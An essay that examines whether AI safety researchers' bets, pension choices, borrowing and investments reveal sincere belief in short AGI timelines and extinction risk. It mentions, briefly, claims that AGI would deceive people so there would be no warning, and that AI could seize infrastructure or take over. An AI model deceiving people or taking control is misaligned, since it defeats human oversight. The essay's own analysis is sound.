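Caplan judges the bet himself, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that the economy crossed either threshold. Caplan also has to count production that official statistics might leave out, such as goods that AI systems make in space for their own purposes. If either man dies, no money changes hands, but a backup judge still names a winner. Karnofsky can therefore collect after a disaster that both men survive, when the money might be worth a lot to him, but not after extinction. The $1,000 he could lose is also a small sum for him, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

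In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of current AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, where he was senior adviser on preparing for AGI. Their bet, set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs a 91% probability of winning to break even, so accepting these odds implies that he was very confident in his forecast.

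The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. Brundage cannot win without at least one of the last three, even if AI manages all the others. A panel that the two men choose together decides what counts. They have already had to specify the length and quality of the obituaries that AI must write, and they narrowed the task of translating mathematical proofs into computer-checkable form after a mathematician raised concerns about it.

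In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Gary Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has since solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The judges might count one of those solutions as a Nobel-calibre discovery, or they might say that a proof is not the "paradigm-shifting" science the task requires.

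The bet is weaker evidence of belief than the odds suggest because, according to a footnote, both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins. The result therefore decides only who picks the charities. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity would do 80% as much good as his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000. His break-even probability is still 91%, because the value of winning shrinks in the same proportion, but he would lose much less by being wrong.

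Wording can also stop a bet from happening. In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the US economy would still be normal in three years. He preferred economic figures to "fuzzy terms like AGI" because vague words let people change the standard later (quoted in Kling, *AI and the Economy*). His conditions included unemployment of no more than 18% and no occupation losing half its jobs, and he would lose if any one of them failed. Readers pointed out that some official occupations are so narrow that one could halve without an AI revolution. If ten independent conditions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 60%. Traders on the Manifold prediction market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 61% chance.

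According to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander balked at the terms. This is weak evidence about his timeline, because someone who expects AGI by 2030 might well also expect unemployment to be below 18% in early 2029.

### An offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022 a forum post gave a better than 30% chance that AI would be extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and another forecaster, Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones. The milestones were high scores on three tests (general knowledge, competition mathematics and programming), a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, a training run that cost $1 billion, a robot that could load and unload a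 dishwasher, and a very reliable self-driving Tesla. People could bet against them at even odds on the period up to January 2026, or stake $3 for every $1 of theirs on the period up to January 2030.

Two people accepted the bets. A forum user called Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger, who works on AI safety, staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Helm-Burger wrote that he wanted to convince people he took his beliefs seriously, and that the amount wouldn't change his life much.

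Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, each at least two years before the first deadline, and both paid. One of the winners had promised to spend the money on equipment for his safety research. Later progress supported their decision to concede. In 2025 an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts as a hit.

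Barnett found afterwards that he had misjudged nearly every milestone. A model could get 25% on the general knowledge test by guessing, and about 80% of the competition mathematics problems were routine. He was surprised that more people hadn't bet against him. One reader suspected that the lack of takers was evidence about "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs", since dozens or hundreds of forum members with short timelines had seen the offer. Barnett answered that few people had realised how easy the milestones were.

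The terms also gave believers good reasons to refuse. The 2030 version favoured only bettors who thought at least two milestones were more than 75% likely, and the post that provoked the offer had put the probability of dangerous AI at only a little over 30%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so believers should find them much more likely. One critic pointed out that someone who set aside $3,000 for nearly eight years would gain only a third, about 3.8% a year, and could expect more from an index fund. Another would-be taker wanted the bet to be void if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down, and a reader asked whether OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 would count as slowing down.

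Only one person bet, which is harder to explain for the even-odds version, because anyone who thought AGI more likely than not by January 2026 should have expected to profit from it. But few people expected AGI that soon, and $500 is a small reward for agreeing terms with a stranger and waiting almost four years.

| Bettor who expects more from AI | Risks | Could win | Break-even | Break-even if winnings are worth half |
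|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, against Caplan | $1,000 | $5,000 | 17% | 29% |
| Albanie, against Ho | $25,000 | $100,000 | 20% | 33% |
| Tomás B., against Barnett and Besiroglu | $500 | $500 | 50% | 67% |
| Helm-Burger, against Barnett and Besiroglu | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | 86% |
| Brundage, against Marcus | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% | 95% |

Critics have made their largest offers to Elon Musk, who isn't a safety researcher. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged his forecasts of AGI. Two years later, Marcus challenged his prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Musk took neither bet. He was right to refuse the second, but his refusals reveal little about what he believed, because even $10 million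 is a small sum to one of the world's richest people.

The *AI 2027* scenario invited bets when it was published and promised $100 to anyone who found an error in it. At least one reader reports making a bet with its forecasters about US economic growth.

### Accurate forecasts and honest motives

People who expect rapid AI progress have done well in bets on what AI can do. Caplan wrote in 2023 that he would probably lose an earlier bet with Barnett about whether AI could pass his exams. Forecasts more widely have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd, who writes about AI and careers and is not a safety researcher, graded eighteen months of predictions, including his own. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected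 AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054.

Todd expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. Moll and deBoer are therefore ahead in their bets so far, and their opponents will win only if the economy changes abruptly in the next few years.

Todd's ranking also shows why accuracy is poor evidence of motive. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, although they had the most to gain from exaggerating. If accurate forecasts showed honest motives, the company leaders would be more honest than the superforecasters, who had no AI products to sell. More likely, the company leaders could see what was coming,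 whatever their reasons for talking about it.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. Publishing an unfavourable grade is some evidence of good faith, but a forecaster who cared only about his reputation might do the same, because the forecast was still more accurate than most.

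A winning bet has the same limitation. If growth reaches 15% in 2030, Albanie will receive $100,000, and people will take his next forecast more seriously because he was right about the economy. But his willingness in 2026 to risk $25,000 is equally good evidence of what he believed whether he wins or loses.

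## Retirement saving

Few safety researchers have bet money on their forecasts, but many can save for retirement through an employer. In the US, they usually do this with a 401(k). The employee contributes part of her salary before tax, and her employer often adds to it. If she withdraws the money before age 59½, she normally owes a 10% penalty as well as income tax. A 40-year-old who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years doesn't expect to live long enough to withdraw her savings without that penalty.

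Nate Soares says he acts on this reasoning. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said on a podcast in October 2026. Gioino reports that Soares still has the 401(k) he opened as an engineer at Google. A year earlier, Soares had told The Atlantic that he put nothing into his 401(k) because he didn't expect the world to be around (Wong 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a similar reason, saying he expected the world to be fully automated by the time he could draw on a pension, if people were still around.

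Hendrycks's reason is harder to interpret than Soares's, because full automation could make everyone rich or wipe out wages, and only the first is a reason to save less. Pujol (2026), in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, notes that Elon Musk also told people in January not to worry about retirement, but for the opposite reason from Soares. Soares was clearer about what he expects, telling the podcast that he was not "an AI job apocalypse guy" but "an AI kills all humans guy". At his odds, the log formula implies that a household that would otherwise save 10% of its income should save about 2%, and many people wouldn't bother to open an account for that amount.

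### How much Soares's account reveals

Soares's job change explains part of what he said. He left Google in 2014 to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and contributions to Google's 401(k) plan come out of a Google salary. Anyone who left that year would have been unable to add to their Google 401(k) for the past twelve years, whatever they thought about AI. His statement that he doesn't save for retirement at all is more informative, because he could have paid into an individual retirement account, which Americans can open without an employer.

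Soares may also have had less to save, since small nonprofits usually pay much less than Google. But he presumably took the nonprofit job because he thought AI was dangerous, so the same belief may explain both his lower salary and his neglected pension.

Critics prefer a third explanation, publicity. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, calls Soares's warnings a "schtick" that has brought him and Eliezer Yudkowsky media appearances, book deals and access to politicians. Soares did have good reason to mention his retirement savings to a journalist. When Wong's article came out, his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was a month from publication, and he told Wong that he now cared much more about raising awareness than about research.

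If he is right about the dates, he stopped contributing to his pension roughly ten years before he had a book to sell, when few journalists had heard of his institute. That makes it less likely that he stopped for show. But he may have let the pension lapse because he had changed jobs, and only later come to describe this as a matter of principle. Outsiders cannot check the date or the motive, because the accounts are private and he is the only source for both.

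If he has stopped saving for retirement, as he says, the decision will be expensive should humanity survive. Ten yearly payments of $10,000 would have grown to about $138,000 at 7% a year, and American savers can't go back and use earlier years' contribution limits. An advocate who cared only about the effect on his audience could have kept contributing while claiming to have stopped.

Soares's habit of not saving also began too early to reveal much about his present timeline. If he had thought in 2016 that humanity probably had less than ten years left, he would have been wrong, but he could have given up on a pension then just by expecting AI to kill everyone before he was about sixty. If his timeline has shortened since, he couldn't have cut his contributions in response, because he was already making none.

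### Two young men at RAND

*No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes a story from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was planning for nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, turned down what Ellsberg calls an "extremely generous" retirement plan because neither believed, in his late twenties, that he had a chance of collecting.

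Their position resembled that of safety researchers at the AI companies. They had access to secret intelligence estimates, believed they understood the danger better than the generals or the public did, and thought they were working to save the world. They made their pension decisions without a public audience, so the decisions are good evidence that they meant what they said. However, Ellsberg was describing his motives nearly sixty years later and may have remembered them as simpler than they were. He was also wrong, as the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the Air Force thought. He died in 2023 at ninety-two.

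Young people have reason to give up on a pension at a much lower annual risk of dying from AI than older people do, because the risk accumulates over more years. If that risk is a constant 2% a year, a 28-year-old has a 47% chance of surviving to 65, ignoring other causes of death, while a 55-year-old has an 82% chance. Many safety researchers are young, so those who stop saving may not expect an AI catastrophe soon.

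### What people say on forums

*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 16 February 2024) is the best-known report about a whole workplace, but it is second-hand. It describes a conversation in the kitchen at a London party in the summer of 2022. An unnamed AI alignment researcher cheerfully told Tobes that none of the researcher's colleagues took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes warns that his memory is "so so". The researcher may also have been guessing, since few people know what all their colleagues pay in.

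The post's title overstates what the researcher said. British law requires employers to enrol most staff in a pension that receives at least 8% of a band of their pay. The employer must contribute at least 3%, and the rest usually comes from the employee's own pay and tax relief. Staff can opt out, but the researcher's colleagues apparently did not. Contributing the minimum is sensible for someone who will probably never need a pension, because she gets her employer's compulsory contribution and locks away little of her own money.

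However, employees who have never thought about AGI behave in much the same way. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research body, found in *Employees do not increase pension contribution rates* that fewer than one in a hundred private-sector employees actively raise their contribution rate after a 10% pay rise. Paying off a mortgage or getting larger tax incentives doesn't lead them to save more either. The colleagues' reason for taking the minimum is therefore more informative than the fact that they took it, but the public account of that reason is secondhand, based on one man's memory of a colleague's remark.

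Readers of the post reported both choices. One replied, "Datapoint: I put money in my pension," and another was still saving for retirement through a pension and other means. After a week in which Google and OpenAI had announced impressive new models, a third regretted every dollar he had put into his Australian pension. He said his median date for AGI had hardly moved, but he now saw less chance of a very long delay. That chance is more relevant to a saver than the median. If two people both have a median of 2035, but one puts a 30% chance on AGI arriving after 2060 and the other 5%, the first has much more use for an ordinary pension.

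Members of the same forum had described their own choices in an earlier thread, which began before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. One had opted out of workplace pensions and put off having a second child. Another was still saving for retirement but spent more freely than before. A third had once aimed to save 70% of their income and was now content with 30–50%, because they saw a real chance of transformative AI within ten years and could hardly imagine their savings rate mattering if it came. These answers are more useful than an account balance at one point in time, because each describes a change and the reason for it. But most of the writers didn't say whether they worked on AI safety.

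The question came up again on 18 November 2026, when Annapurna asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (2026) whether the recent shift to shorter timelines had led anyone to stop saving or work less. Neither of the first two people to answer had stopped saving. StanislavKrym argued that people who fear ending up in a permanent underclass have no reason to reduce their savings. Ustice, who was trying to be more careful with money, wrote that someone who puts their chance of dying within two years at 80% should still prepare to survive, because they would have decades left to live if they did.

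Ustice is right that such a person should still save something, though much less than if they had never heard of AI. We can't tell from the threads how common any of these choices is among safety researchers, because respondents chose whether to answer, and there seems to be no representative survey.

### Why a believer might keep paying in

Three days after Tobes's post, Jeff Kaufman (2024) argued in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* that people with short timelines are often wrong to avoid retirement accounts. Kaufman, a programmer who now works on detecting engineered pandemics, is not an AI safety researcher. He had met people who kept their savings in ordinary accounts for flexibility because they expected AI either to kill them or to go so well that they wouldn't need the money. He replied that the chance of wanting money in old age is still large enough to plan for, and that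 retirement accounts are less restrictive and safer than they look.

Kaufman makes the case with the Roth 401(k), in which the saver pays income tax before contributing, then owes no tax on the growth or on withdrawals in retirement. In an ordinary account she would pay tax on the whole gain, including the part due to inflation, so the Roth's advantage is larger when inflation is high. She can move the money to an individual Roth account and then withdraw her own contributions without tax or penalty. Five years after opening the account, she also has some ways to withdraw the growth early, such as through a series of regular payments or in certain hardships. Her employer may not allow these moves while she still works there, and Kaufman wouldn't use such an account for money she needs soon, such as a deposit on a house.

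Retirement accounts also offer legal protection. About the first $1.5 million is safe in a bankruptcy, and someone who wins a lawsuit against the saver can't take her 401(k). Officials deciding who qualifies for need-based aid generally count ordinary savings but not retirement savings. Kaufman expects that future rules will mostly treat retirement accounts the same way. This matters most to someone who expects to lose her job to AI but survive, since she may need both her savings and public support.

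An employer's matching contribution can outweigh the early-withdrawal penalty. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) makes an exception to its rule of thumb for generous matching. Suppose a 35-year-old pays 24% income tax and has $1,000 of salary to spare. If she takes it as pay, she has $760 after tax. If she puts it into a traditional 401(k) and her employer adds 50 cents for each dollar, the account holds $1,500. If she then withdraws it early, she pays 24% in income tax and a 10% penalty, $510 in all, and keeps $990, which is 30% more than if she had taken the pay.

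The table extends the example to later withdrawals, on the assumption that her investments grow by 7% a year, her income tax rate stays the same, and she pays 15% tax on the gains in an ordinary account when she sells. She owes no penalty on withdrawals at sixty.

| Use of $1,000 of salary | Withdrawn at once | After 5 years | After 25 years, at sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it as pay and invest it | $760 | $1,020 | $3,620 |
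| Contribute it, no match | $660 | $926 | $4,125 |
| Contribute it, 50% match | $990 | $1,389 | $6,187 |

The match makes the retirement account better in every column. At these tax rates, any match above about 15% makes up for the penalty. Without a match, the account leaves her worse off if she withdraws early. One forum user pays in the maximum anyway, reasoning that years of untaxed growth will probably be worth the 10% penalty. In this example, the growth would take about thirty-one years to make up for the penalty, and by then she would be sixty-six and no longer owe it. People who trade often, and so pay tax on their gains every year, would break even sooner.

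The example also shows how pessimistic someone must be for refusing the match to make sense. She may have to wait before she can withdraw the money, and she gets nothing if everyone dies first. Suppose that investment growth exactly compensates her for waiting. If she has to wait a year, she should refuse only if she puts the chance of extinction in that year above 23%. Even Shlegeris's 20%, which includes outcomes less severe than extinction, is too low. But American employers can make staff wait up to six years to own the whole match. With a five-year wait, the threshold falls to about 5% a year. Soares's odds imply at least 6.7% a year, so he could reasonably refuse such an offer. A researcher who accepted Hubinger's minimum of about 1% should take it.

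Retirement saving also protects researchers if their timelines are wrong, and AGI forecasts change much faster than pensions do. In August 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, told Wong that they had pushed back their timelines for superintelligence. By November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A researcher can stop contributing whenever her timeline shortens, but she can't later make up for all the years she missed, so she has reason to keep contributing while she is unsure.

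Continuing to contribute is therefore very weak evidence that a researcher doesn't believe her stated timeline, especially if she contributes only enough to get the full employer match. Stopping is better evidence that she does believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of researchers who expect extinction before retirement contribute nothing, and that 15% of those who don't expect it also contribute nothing, because of low pay, a change of job or neglect. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a researcher expects extinction before retirement should raise it to 73% if she has stopped contributing and lower it to 41% if she hasn't.

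### The Kaufmans' accounts for 2025

Kaufman's finances show that looking only at someone's retirement account can be misleading. He and his wife, Julia, have given half their income to charity since 2014. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that in 2025 they gave away $142,488, or 81% of their income, because they thought they were in a critical period for preventing an AI disaster. They took $72,000 out of their ordinary savings to do so, but still put $51,564 into retirement accounts, the most they could.

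The couple's total savings fell by about $20,000, before counting investment returns, even though they contributed to their retirement accounts. (Kaufman notes that this figure mixes pre-tax and after-tax money.) They used the retirement accounts for the reasons he had given in 2024, and their response to AI showed up in another account. A critic who saw only the retirement contributions would have concluded that they expected a long and ordinary future.

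Writing the post also convinced him that he and his wife should stop making the contributions so that they could donate more. He argues that long-term savings would be mostly useless if AI goes very badly, and that the family wouldn't need more money if it goes very well. Their savings would buy them a better life only if AI turns out not to matter much, which he thinks is becoming unlikely. He gives a 55% chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028, mostly because of AI. That includes about 10% for futures in which he and his readers are dead, 10% for very good ones and 35% for strange ones in between.

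The three futures leave out the possibility that AI destroys wages while savings keep their value, though Kaufman discusses something close to it in a footnote. He thinks his family's largest financial risk is a future that is bad but not fatal, and he doubts that moderately higher savings would make much difference there. That view is less risky for him because the family would have about $1 million after paying off the house, and they also collect $4,800 a month in rent.

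Readers disagreed about how much the decision proved. In the replies to *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, one reader offered it as an answer to people who wonder whether those who warn of imminent AI risk take their own beliefs seriously. Another pointed out that a family whose net worth rises while it gives away 80% of its income must be close to retirement, so further contributions would make little sense anyway. Its net worth had risen 18% after inflation that year, mainly because of shares in the retirement accounts. A third reader, with far smaller savings, found the post a little worrying and wondered whether to donate less and build a more solid pension.

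The objection is fair for the retirement contributions, since the couple would give up little by ending them. It is weaker for the $72,000, which they could have kept but gave away on top of already very large donations. Their motive also differs from Soares's. Kaufman wants to stop contributing mainly because he thinks money can do unusual good now, and someone who expected to live to ninety could stop for the same reason.

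In May 2026 he had only concluded that the family should stop contributing to their retirement accounts. He has published the family's finances every two years since 2014, and he predicts that by 2028 they will have given away everything outside those accounts. The next update should also show whether the contributions ended.

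## Borrowing and investing

Someone who stops paying into a pension may just move the money to another account. Critics think people who expect doom should go much further. Caplan says they should borrow heavily and enjoy their last years, while the economist Tyler Cowen says they should bet against the stock market. It would be hard to use the same money for both, because borrowing gives people more to spend now and less later, while betting on a crash means giving up money now in the hope of having more later.

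### Borrowing in the expectation of doom

Suppose a researcher borrows $100,000 at a fixed 8% and agrees to repay it in ten equal yearly payments of $14,903. She thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone just after her fifth payment, and that otherwise life will go on as usual. She will pay $149,029 in total if humanity survives and $74,515 if it doesn't, or $111,772 on average. For her, the loan is about as cheap as a 2.5% loan would be for someone who sees no such risk.

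| Interest rate | Yearly payment | Left to spend if the world ends after year five | Equivalent rate for someone with no fear of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $13,587 | $32,066 | 0.4% |
| 8% | $14,903 | $25,485 | 2.5% |
| 10% | $16,275 | $18,627 | 4.5% |

Given her fear of extinction, the effective rate on each loan is about 5.5 percentage points lower for her, so a 6% loan is nearly free. At 10%, roughly the rate Colbourn reported for loans against his cryptocurrency, she has little reason to borrow unless she is fairly impatient.

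The loan also adds little to her spending in her last years. At 8%, she will have repaid three-quarters of the money before the world ends, so she can spend only about $5,100 more a year, which her neighbours would hardly notice. If a lender let her repay everything at the end, as in a prepaid bet, she could spend the whole $100,000 and would have an even chance of never owing the $215,892. The equivalent rate would fall to 0.8%. But banks don't share her forecast and want payments to begin at once.

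Long mortgages come closer to what she wants, because the early payments are mostly interest. After fifteen years of a 30-year mortgage at 7%, the borrower still owes 74% of the original sum. A home-equity loan would let her borrow against a house she already owns while living in it, but the lender could take the house if she lost her job to AI and couldn't pay. Borrowing is therefore most dangerous for someone who expects AI to wipe out wages without killing people.

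No safety researcher appears to have said publicly that they took out a mortgage or home-equity loan because of their timeline. Yanni, a forum user, asked people who expected AGI soon what they had changed in their lives, and suggested renting instead of buying, or accepting mortgage terms they would normally refuse. Respondents described quitting jobs and living cheaply, but no loans. One, who had moved across the Pacific in 2021 to join Anthropic, thought almost nothing Yanni suggested was worth the risk of very large losses, since even someone who was wrong only about the timing "could have a remarkably bad time".

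### Betting on a crash

Cowen asked people who expected doom whether they were shorting the market, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Many answered that there is no way to short the apocalypse. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he replied that they could profit from signs of trouble before the end and send the money to Somalia to relieve suffering in the meantime.

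In August 2026 he made the more specific recommendation of spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keeping the rest of the portfolio in shares (Marginal Revolution, *Mistakes in financial economics*, 2026). A put option gives its holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. The puts he recommends set that price far below the current one, so they are cheap and pay out only in a severe crash. The buyer can lose no more than the price of the puts, whereas a short seller's losses have no limit.

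Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw some chance that it would kill everyone. Chivers thought betting against the market would be a terrible idea if AI boosted the economy and pointless if it killed everyone. Puts would pay off in a third case, in which AI does enough harm to frighten investors while everyone is still alive. Cowen thinks many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios pass through such a stage. He suspects that people who worry about AI don't buy puts because, deep down, they sense that it won't be so bad.

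Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $30 in a crash, and the risk of an ordinary crash justifies only 60 cents of the price, since crash insurance usually costs more than it pays out on average. To justify the other 40 cents, the third case must add at least 1.3 percentage points a year to the chance of a crash that the holder can profit from. Hubinger's minimum of about 1% a year is too low even if investors were certain to panic before extinction, unless he also expects lesser disasters. Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover within a year is enough if there is at least a 13% chance that a crash would come before the takeover.

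Many of the people Cowen debated at a 2024 conference in Berkeley insisted that there would be no warning, because AGI would be good at deception. Cowen thinks this makes their position look weak, because if markets won't fall in advance, nothing that happens in the coming years will persuade even a few more investors. He asks what the believers know that is so hard to pass on. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), he repeats the point to someone who claimed that AIs would control all infrastructure before any human started to worry, noting that this person was already worried.

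That is a good answer to anyone who expects the evidence to accumulate in public, but a weaker one to someone who expects investors to see the danger and keep their shares anyway. AI companies' profits could keep growing until the day of a takeover, so a shareholder who feared extinction would have little reason to sell unless she planned to spend the money right away.

Cowen adds that if the world ends too suddenly for the holder to cash in, she has not lowered her standard of living, because she bought the puts out of her savings. This is true only if she would otherwise have left the money in savings. If she would have spent it on holidays, or given it to a safety charity as the Kaufmans did, she gave up the holidays or the donation. Cowen also dismisses the objection, raised by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, that worriers don't know which shares to bet against. He thinks a danger that would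 leave most shares unharmed isn't very systemic. He also says worriers don't need ten-year options, since they can buy new ones as the old ones expire. However, at $10,000 a year, this would cost $100,000 over ten years.

Owning put options would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than not owning them would be of insincerity, because few households buy puts, whatever they fear. If 5% of sincere believers and 1% of other researchers owned puts, an observer who initially thought a researcher had a 50% chance of being sincere should raise that to 83% if she owns puts, but lower it only to 49% if she doesn't.

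People may also bet on a crash for reasons unrelated to AI doom. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt, who helps run a training programme for safety researchers, agreed to pay Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) $5,000 if the market didn't crash by the end of 2026. Marcus agreed to pay him $25,000 if it did. The bet defines a crash as at least two of three companies falling below set revenues, such as $1.6 billion a year for OpenAI and $400 million for Anthropic. Both now earn many times that, so Remmelt will almost certainly lose. His side of the bet suited someone who thought AI was a bubble, which is nearly the opposite of expecting AGI soon.

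### Buying AI shares

People who expect powerful AI have a reason not to bet against the market, since AI may make companies very rich before it harms anyone. *The end times portfolio is long*, a 2024 reply to Cowen reposted as *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), mentions the view that people worried about AI should buy AI-related shares instead.

Some of them have given others the same advice. The columnist Matthew Yglesias, who isn't a safety researcher, writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that he made money by following their tip to buy Nvidia. He didn't follow their advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in its shares, which would also have made him money. He knows prominent safety people who recommend large investments in out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay only if the market rises a lot.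 He explains that people in AI safety believe first that AI will transform the economy and second that it might kill everyone, and that the first belief matters more for an investor.

Cowen had already dismissed such investments as evidence, because shares earn a normal return on average even if their owner is wrong about AI. He wrote, "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul." He is right that holding Nvidia doesn't show that a researcher fears extinction, because someone who expects AI to go wonderfully would hold it too. Yglesias himself finds it "a little embarrassing" for the safety side that its views are so hard to tell from optimism. But a heavy bet on AI is some evidence that a researcher believes her stated timeline. The call options are better evidence than the shares, because the buyer loses her whole stake if the market rises only at its usual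 pace.

Employees of AI companies often hold large amounts of their employer's stock because the company pays them in it. Their holdings become informative when they could sell and choose not to.

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund, probably has the largest AI portfolio with a link to safety research. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, once worked on alignment at OpenAI and wrote in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible. According to Cowen, the fund lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026. He didn't consider the loss a particularly worrying sign for AI. An investor can be right about when AGI will arrive and still lose heavily if other people sell first. The fund is also a poor guide to Aschenbrenner's beliefs, because fund managers earn fees for investing other people's money.

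### Running down savings

Daniel Kokotajlo has given the clearest account of a safety researcher spending his savings. Rob Price interviewed him for Business Insider's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker* (August 2025), which Huxiu later published in Chinese as *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026). Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28, two years before he joined OpenAI. He told Price that he had a lot of money, especially from equity, and planned to spend it all, ending each year with less than the year before.

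Such a plan is harder to follow than it sounds. Someone with $1 million that earns 5% a year would have to spend or give away all her take-home pay plus more than $50,000. If much of the money is in shares that double in value, she could spend lavishly and still end the year richer. Price reported only Kokotajlo's plan, not his accounts, which would show whether he has managed it. Even the accounts would not reveal his p(doom), since he might be spending because he expects to be rich. He said he knew of many other AI researchers who were doing the same, but he didn't name them.

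Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Anthropic, has also stopped saving for retirement, because he found it hard to imagine his money sitting in an account until he was sixty, when the world would be so different. This reason could apply to almost any future with AGI.

A researcher whom Price calls Henry works at a small safety-focused lab and thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten all human life within a few years. He gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits and is building a shelter against engineered germs, with a pressurised tent, air filters and three years' supply of food. He expects the shelter to cost less than $10,000.

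Henry asked for a false name because people look down on "preppers", so he had little to gain in reputation from the shelter. This makes his account more credible than those of most people who describe their choices in public. But the shelter doesn't show that his 50% is sincere. US regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a $10,000 shelter is worth building if it raises one person's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points.

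People outside safety research responded to their expectations about AI in opposite ways. Aella, a sex researcher with a large online following, was gradually spending her savings because she feared that AI would kill everyone. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, saw the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), a couple called Sharon and Anton said that a college savings plan for their children, aged eight and six, felt absurd because they expected AI to be smarter than most humans.

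The philosopher David Thorstad, who distrusts dramatic AI forecasts, has slightly increased his savings because of AI, according to Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* An observer who took spending as a sign of belief in those forecasts and saving as a sign of doubt would correctly classify Thorstad as a doubter, but would miss that AI was his reason for saving more.

### Interest rates and the beliefs of investors

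Economists can also study how a belief shared by many investors affects prices. Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates would be high if investors widely expected AGI soon, because people who expect either extinction or great wealth want to save less and borrow more.

A bond that pays $100 in ten years illustrates why the two outcomes have such similar effects. Suppose all investors think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before then. For simplicity, assume they have log utility and are perfectly patient, and that their spending would stay the same without AGI. The second column shows what the $100 would be worth to them after AGI, measured in today's satisfaction.

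| What investors expect AGI to do | Worth of the $100 after AGI | Bond's price today | Yearly yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | $0 | $50 | 7.2% |
| Make them ten times richer | $10 | $55 | 6.2% |
| Leave their spending as it is | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| Cut their spending by a quarter | $133 | $117 | −1.5% |

Investors who expect AI to make them rich value the bond almost as little as those who expect to die. Investors who expect AI to make them poorer (the last row) are the exception, because they will pay more for a bond and accept a negative yield.

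Chow and colleagues first published the argument as an online essay in early 2023, when real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AGI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Their later paper used surveys from many countries to argue that expecting faster growth raises long-term real rates, a link some earlier research had disputed.

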